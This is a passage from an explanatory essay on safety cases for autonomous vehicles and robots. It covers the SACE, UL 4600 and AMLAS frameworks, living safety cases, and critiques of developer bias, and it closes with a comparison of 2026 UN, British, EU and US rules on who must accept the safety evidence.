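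All of this depends on the starting confidence, and a company has an obvious interest in a high one. The driving data can also mislead. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor whose log records that it failed but not whether it braked needlessly or missed a hazard. The paper shows that assessors who try to use such a log cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

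Salako and Muhammad also describe a way to deploy cars while there is still little evidence that they are safe, which its inventors call "confidence bootstrapping". The company starts with a fleet so small that, even on a pessimistic estimate, it expects little harm over the next stretch of driving. If that stretch goes well, the estimate improves and the fleet can grow. The first passengers and pedestrians still bear some risk, but fewer people are exposed to it than if the company had launched everywhere at once.

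## What must a safety case argue, and who has to accept it?

Proofs, monitors and mileage each support only part of the claim that a machine is safe. A safety case combines them in one argument. It divides the claim into smaller ones until evidence, such as a test report, can support each one. The York guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, SACE, provides a template for such an argument. The current version, 1.1, dates from July 2026 and mainly revises the part on verification.

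### One claim, eight stages

The top claim in SACE is that the system is "sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life". Hawkins and colleagues divide this claim in two. Developers must show that the system is safe inside its operating domain and that it stays safe if it leaves. A machine can leave its domain without making a mistake. For example, a farm robot approved for rain but not snow may be halfway across a field when the rain turns to snow.

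Developers build the argument in eight stages. The examples below are for a robot that delivers packages in an office.

| Stage | What the developers have to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | They have described where and how the robot works in enough detail | One floor, office hours, dry floors |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | They have found the dangerous combinations of situation and decision | The robot keeps its speed with a person in its path |
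| 3. Safe operating concept | Their rules for the robot as a whole would prevent the harm | It stops before reaching anyone |
| 4. Safety requirements | The requirements for each part add up to those rules | The scanner detects a person from 3 metres away |
| 5. Design | The design can meet the requirements | Two types of sensor, because one misses glass |
| 6. Hazardous failures | They have found and dealt with dangers that the design itself creates | Low sun through a window blinds the camera |
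| 7. Operation outside the domain | The robot detects that it has left the domain and responds safely | On a wet floor, it stops beside the wall |
| 8. Verification | Tests or proofs show that the robot meets its requirements | Staged encounters and brake tests |

Developers may have to return to an earlier stage after a later discovery. For example, if the design review in stage 5 turns up a new hazard, they have to revise the list from stage 2 and everything that depends on it.

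In stage 2, for each decision the robot makes, the developers compare the real situation with the robot's information about it. If somebody is standing in the corridor and the robot has detected them, it can carry on, slow down, go around them or stop. Slowing down only makes the collision milder, and stopping may block the corridor. If the robot hasn't detected them, it will probably carry on at full speed. A false detection can also be dangerous. For example, a car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there may be hit from behind.

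Stage 6 uses a list of prompts to find subtler errors. Some are traditional, such as "more" (the software detects two objects where there is one) and "part of" (it detects only part of an object). Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding "erroneous but credible" for wrong information that looks plausible. The Cruise robotaxi's record of a side impact would fit this description.

For stage 7, the machine needs a boundary it can measure. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that may drive itself only up to a certain intensity of rain. The car can't measure that intensity directly, so it uses the point at which its automatic wipers switch to their fast setting. This is acceptable because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the limit. If a person is supposed to take over at the boundary, the developers need evidence for that plan too. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that drivers can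 need around 35 seconds to steer steadily again.

### The argument for one robot

Suppose the employer and the staff of an office agree that "sufficiently safe" means no more than one collision with a person a year. A much shortened safety case for the delivery robot might then look like this:

| | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A | The robot is sufficiently safe on this floor | B and F |
| B | Inside its operating domain, it hits at most one person a year | C, D and E |
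| C | The list of hazardous scenarios is complete | Analysis of the robot's decisions, an outside review, two weeks of corridor recordings |
| D | It detects people in its path from 3 metres away | 3,000 staged encounters without a miss |
| E | It stops within half a metre | Brake tests with a full load |
| F | Outside its domain, it stops where it harms nobody | Trials with wet floors and fire alarms |

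The evidence for D is too weak for the claim it supports, even though the robot missed no one in 3,000 encounters. By the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials, this result shows with 95% confidence that the robot misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000. If it meets someone in its path 100 times a day, 250 days a year, it could still miss 25 people a year. Even if nine in ten of them step aside, it would hit two or three. The developers can fix this by running more tests. Under the same assumptions, 7,500 encounters without a miss would be enough.

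**C is the weakest step** because more tests of the same kind would not help. Suppose everyone in the 3,000 staged encounters was standing or walking, but a technician lies down to reach a cable under a desk, with both legs in the corridor. If the developers never listed this scenario, the encounters provide no evidence about it. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario for a complex, open place such as a city street, so they require a separate argument that the list is good enough. They suggest checking the list against recordings from real use.

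A weak step limits confidence in the whole argument. If an assessor is only 70% confident in C, they cannot be more than 70% confident that C, D, E and F are all true, however good the brake tests are. They can be at least 80% confident that all four are true if they are 95% confident in each, however their doubts are related.

### What SACE leaves to others

SACE covers the work developers do before a system enters service, including thinking ahead about operation and maintenance. It does not cover safety management during use, so for the delivery robot, somebody else has to decide who reads the collision reports and who can take the robot out of service.

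SACE also covers one system at a time. Developers have to consider other robots that theirs may meet, but not what happens when several work together. A complete SACE argument for one robotaxi could therefore have missed the queue for remote helpers that left Waymo's cars standing in San Francisco. Engineers in other fields have the same problem. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes telephone networks in which one controller raises throughput while another saves energy. Each decision is reasonable, but together they can make the service worse. Belter and Głąbowski found no unified method for assuring such combinations.

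The largest omission is the meaning of "sufficiently safe", which SACE assumes that somebody has already defined. Hawkins and colleagues show how hard this is with a consultation by the UK's Law Commission, which offered three standards for self-driving cars:

- as safe as a competent and careful driver
- as safe as a driver who never causes an accident
- safer than the average driver

None of the three standards won a majority. The choice of standard affects what counts as evidence. Waymo's crash statistics compare its cars with average human drivers, so they bear directly on the third standard. To apply the first, somebody would have to estimate how often competent and careful drivers crash.

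Hawkins and colleagues also mention a proposal to judge cars by how they perform in specific scenarios instead of on average, so that no group, such as road workers, bears an unfair share of the risk.

### UL 4600 and the learned parts

UL 4600 is an American standard for products that operate without human supervision. It first came out in 2020, and its third edition added self-driving trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). Like SACE, it calls for a safety case. SACE is mostly a procedure for building the argument, while UL 4600 is more like a long checklist for judging one. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* sums up the standard's method as the question "Have you considered this?" (Wagner and Carlan, 2024).

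A long checklist might have helped with the technician on the floor if it included "people lying down". But according to the standard's scope, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, the requirements are necessary but possibly not sufficient, and design teams are expected to add to the lists.

UL 4600 goes further than SACE on what happens after launch. It calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show a claim to be false. Wagner and Carlan, who work for a company that helps developers write safety cases, distinguish these indicators from evidence. Developers usually collect evidence before an assessment to support a claim, whereas they use indicators to keep testing the claim during use. For example, a robotaxi's safety case might claim that the car stays out of closed lanes, with a limit of one entry per 10,000 closures. Seven entries in a day would break that limit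 unless the fleet had passed at least 70,000 closures. Wagner and Carlan say a violation should lead to repairs and possibly to grounding the fleet.

Neither document gives much detail on how to justify a neural network. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out the York group's separate guidance for this, AMLAS, in six stages. The developers first define what the learned part does in the system and turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model. They then justify the data, training, tests and finally the installation in the machine.

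Paterson and colleagues use the example of a road-sign detector. Mistaking a 60 mph sign for a 30 mph one and missing a stop sign each count as one error in an accuracy score, but they cause different accidents. A detector can also read a sign correctly and put it in the wrong place. If a stop sign on a motorway exit seems to apply to the main carriageway, the car may brake hard in fast traffic. The developers therefore have to work out which errors are dangerous in this car before they set a target.

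The safety case needs a separate argument for the training data because the data largely replace a written specification. The model learns from labelled pictures that the developers supply. If none of them shows a sign half covered by snow, the effect is like leaving a requirement out of a specification.

AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples before use and then stay fixed, so it doesn't cover a thermostat that keeps learning in the home. Paterson and colleagues also say they focus mainly on traditional networks, such as image classifiers, and not generative models. A robot whose movements come from a vision-language-action model would need further guidance.

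### Why some doubt remains

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and Lawton, 2019) describes three gaps in the assurance of autonomous systems. The semantic gap arises when developers can't completely specify what the system should do. "Don't hit anyone" is clear to a person, but turning it into requirements for a scanner involves many choices, any of which can lose part of the meaning. The responsibility gap concerns whom to blame when no person had enough control over the outcome, and the liability gap concerns who compensates the victim.

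The gaps make one another worse. In the office, the developers never specified what to do about a person lying down, the employer relied on the developers, and no operator was watching. Each can give a reason why the injury wasn't their fault.

In a later paper, *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) ask what AI-based autonomy would need to reach the same level of integrity as conventional safety-critical systems. They recommend causal models, which describe explicitly what affects what in the system and its surroundings. A simple model for the delivery robot might show that a person's posture determines their height above the floor, and that this height and the scanner's position determine whether the scanner detects them. Anyone who checks the model against the test records would find that every test used people of standing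 height. The developers could then add low postures to C and to the tests for D.

A causal model can still leave out a cause. Burton and colleagues accept that some uncertainty will always remain because the systems and their surroundings are complex. They therefore want developers to keep revisiting the argument and to be open about how strong each claim is. In an honest safety case for the robot, the developers would say that they are much surer of E than of C.

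### Safety cases that change with the machine

A safety case can go out of date when the system or its surroundings change. If new carpet changes a robot's stopping distance, or an update changes its detector, the document still describes the old floor or the old detector until someone revises it. In a living safety case, software links each claim to its evidence and flags the claims that a change affects.

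ENTRUST, a method Radu Calinescu and colleagues published in 2018, completes the assurance argument for a self-reconfiguring system while the system is running. Engineers write most of the argument before use and leave blanks for facts that depend on the current configuration. When the configuration has to change, the system checks the alternatives against its requirements, adopts one that passes and fills in the blanks with the results. Calinescu's team demonstrated the method on a simulated underwater survey vehicle and a currency-trading system. If one of the vehicle's sensors slows down, the software looks for another combination of sensors and speed that still takes enough measurements without using too much energy. If it finds none within two seconds, the vehicle stops.

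Under ENTRUST, the vehicle can fill in its own safety case because engineers have already decided what counts as a pass. It cannot add new requirements or assess a type of hazard that the argument does not cover.

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, want to cover a system's whole life in three phases. Applied to the delivery robot, they would work roughly as follows:

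1. Before use, engineers attach a label to each claim that records which evidence supports it, which assumptions a monitor must check and how much it would cost to produce the evidence again.
2. During use, monitors check the assumptions. If the robot starts to need 0.8 metres to stop, the software reopens claim E. It also reopens a claim if a running confidence score falls below a set level, such as 0.95.
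3. After an update, the software sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. A new detector would make the evidence for D invalid and leave E valid. Engineers then decide which evidence to renew first, based on its cost and its importance for safety.

Abeywickrama and colleagues carried out only the first phase, using an illustrative scenario in which a wheeled robot patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. The robot slows down above one radiation level and stops above a higher one. The researchers checked models of the robot with two verification tools, one for its logic and one for probabilities. Their software turns the second tool's results into a safety argument and rewrites the argument whenever those results change. Engineers still have to link the first tool's results by hand.

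Above the higher level, the robot in this example stays where it is, ignores its operator's commands and waits for someone to retrieve it. A tool can prove that the robot always does this, but an automatic update can't determine whether this is the right behaviour, given that somebody may have to enter the most radioactive part of the building to fetch it.

There is evidence that software can keep parts of a safety case consistent with verification results. There is much less evidence that living safety cases prevent accidents, because neither demonstration involved a fleet in public use. Living safety cases may also leave assessors unaware that software has rewritten much of an argument since they accepted it. A sensible rule would let software withdraw a claim immediately but require a person to approve any claim it restores.

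### Does the developer defend a foregone conclusion?

In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, complained that safety cases tend to "give the answer that the customer or designer wants". The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), written by British safety engineers, concedes that such criticism may well be justified. A safety case is usually defined as a convincing argument that the system is safe, so the people writing it look for evidence that supports this conclusion. They may also examine unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence, or reject new failure reports because they have spent years on the existing argument.

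Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that certification should instead try to show that a system is unsafe. The working group replies that this could replace one bias with another. It prefers a safety case that sets out the arguments for and against safety, or two separate cases, as in a trial. The group thinks a case that fails to establish its top claim can still be a success, because people learn from it that the system isn't ready.

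The two-case version seems more promising because the second author, who writes the "unsafe case", has no stake in the first author's conclusion. For the delivery robot, this author would start with C and look for people the tests left out. For Waymo's freeway service, this author could have started with the seven cars that entered closed lanes in May.

Defenders of safety cases also say that writing an argument down exposes it to challenge. The table for the delivery robot partly supports this, because a reader with only the test reports could not easily have noticed that 3,000 encounters were too few. But this helps only if someone outside the company can read the argument. According to Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, developers need not show any technical information in the safety case to the public or third parties. The assessment report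 records how far the developer met the standard, but not what the safety case contains.

The same page describes one assessor who mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess its technical substance. The people best placed to find a bad assumption may then work for the company that made it. Hawkins and colleagues want reviewers to be more independent the riskier the system is, up to working for a different organisation.

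The critics are therefore largely right about a safety case that its developer writes, checks and keeps private. Their objection is much weaker when someone who can refuse permission also sees the evidence, and the law determines whether there is such a person.

### The new UN rules for driverless vehicles

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two sets because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals, including Britain, Japan and the members of the European Union. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also covers countries outside that system, such as the United States, Canada and China.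 This regulation takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, trucks and some lighter vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules. Under the treaty, countries have six months after formal notification to object to a new regulation, so Regulation 185 could not have come into force by early December 2026.

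Under the new rules, a manufacturer has to provide:

- a safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life, which UN News (2026) says auditors must check
- a safety case for the entire driving task
- results from simulations, test tracks and real roads, with proof that the simulations are credible
- monitoring and reports after the vehicles enter service

The first and last items cover some of what SACE leaves out. The rules also set a standard for "sufficiently safe", which Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* summarises as being at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This was the first option in the Law Commission's consultation. But the drafters relied on this safety argument rather than explicit performance figures, so two authorities could judge the same evidence differently.

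Bennett Jones also notes that the driving system must not rely on software that modifies itself by learning in real time. This keeps an approved car from becoming different from the version the authority assessed. But manufacturers can still update a whole fleet, and an ordinary update caused Waymo's school bus violations. To prevent such faults, an authority has to ask how the company checks its updates.

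### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a standard on which the public consultation had been inconclusive. To get authorisation, a company will have to persuade the transport secretary that its vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false safety information, with heavier penalties if someone then dies or is seriously injured.

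This could make a British safety case more candid than a voluntary one, since leaving out bad news may be an offence. However, the government does not plan to have the full scheme in place until the second half of 2027. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help driverless vehicles reach British roads, but the rules do not replace authorisation under the Act.

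Warehouse and factory robots come under different laws. In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, will replace an older directive on January 20, 2027. It covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", a term it applies to systems that use machine learning. If a component with such behaviour performs a safety function, for example by detecting people and stopping the robot, an independent body has to assess it, rather than the manufacturer declaring that it complies.

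The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the behaviour evolves in foreseeable ways. The control system must also meet three conditions:

- It must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must record data on the safety-related decisions of its software and keep them for a year, so that authorities can check compliance.
- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

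The EU thus permits a machine to learn in a warehouse, which the UN rules forbid on the road, provided that the learning stays within limits. The first condition works like the learning thermostat's fixed minimum temperature and protects people only as well as the limits do. A robot arm could stay within its task and space and still hit a technician who reaches into that space, so the manufacturer has to address that hazard separately.

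### The United States

American federal law doesn't normally require a company to get government approval before selling a vehicle. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment and crash protection and include no general test of how well a computer drives. Once a vehicle is on sale, the federal regulator, NHTSA, can demand information, investigate a suspected defect and order a recall.

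So the company doesn't have to convince NHTSA of anything in advance. Once the vehicles are on the road, the agency has to assemble evidence that something is wrong, often from data the company holds. Twenty-one months into the Tesla visibility investigation, the agency was still asking for counts of missed cases and false alarms.

California requires permits for driverless testing and for public service, so a company must satisfy the state before it does either. The state can also restrict a permit later, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving in November, and require evidence of a specific ability before lifting the restriction.

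| Law | Who must be convinced, and when | What they can demand | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | A national approval authority, before sale | Safety case, audit, tests, reports from use | Adopted, not yet in force |
| Automated Vehicles Act (Britain) | The transport secretary, before authorisation | Evidence that the vehicle drives safely and legally | Full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
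| Machinery Regulation (EU) | An independent body, before sale, if a self-evolving component performs a safety function | Risk assessment, technical documents | Applies from January 20, 2027 |
| US federal law | Normally nobody before sale; NHTSA can act afterwards | Information, crash reports, recalls | In force |
| Californian law | State agencies, before driverless testing or service | Evidence for a permit, which they can later restrict | In force |

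### The people who bear the risk

Hawkins and colleagues point out that passengers and other road users bear the risk of an autonomous car, while the engineers who build it judge whether that risk is acceptable. They ask developers to write down and communicate the basis for this judgement.

The office staff can negotiate. They might accept one collision a year from a light robot with a soft bumper but refuse the same rate from a heavy one. They can also keep the robot out of the corridor if they learn that nobody has tested it with people on the floor, until somebody does. A road worker can't negotiate with every robotaxi company whose cars may come through the cones, so a public authority has to negotiate on road workers' behalf. The authority needs access to the evidence as well as the power to refuse, because otherwise it may approve a well-written argument without being able to check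 its weakest step.
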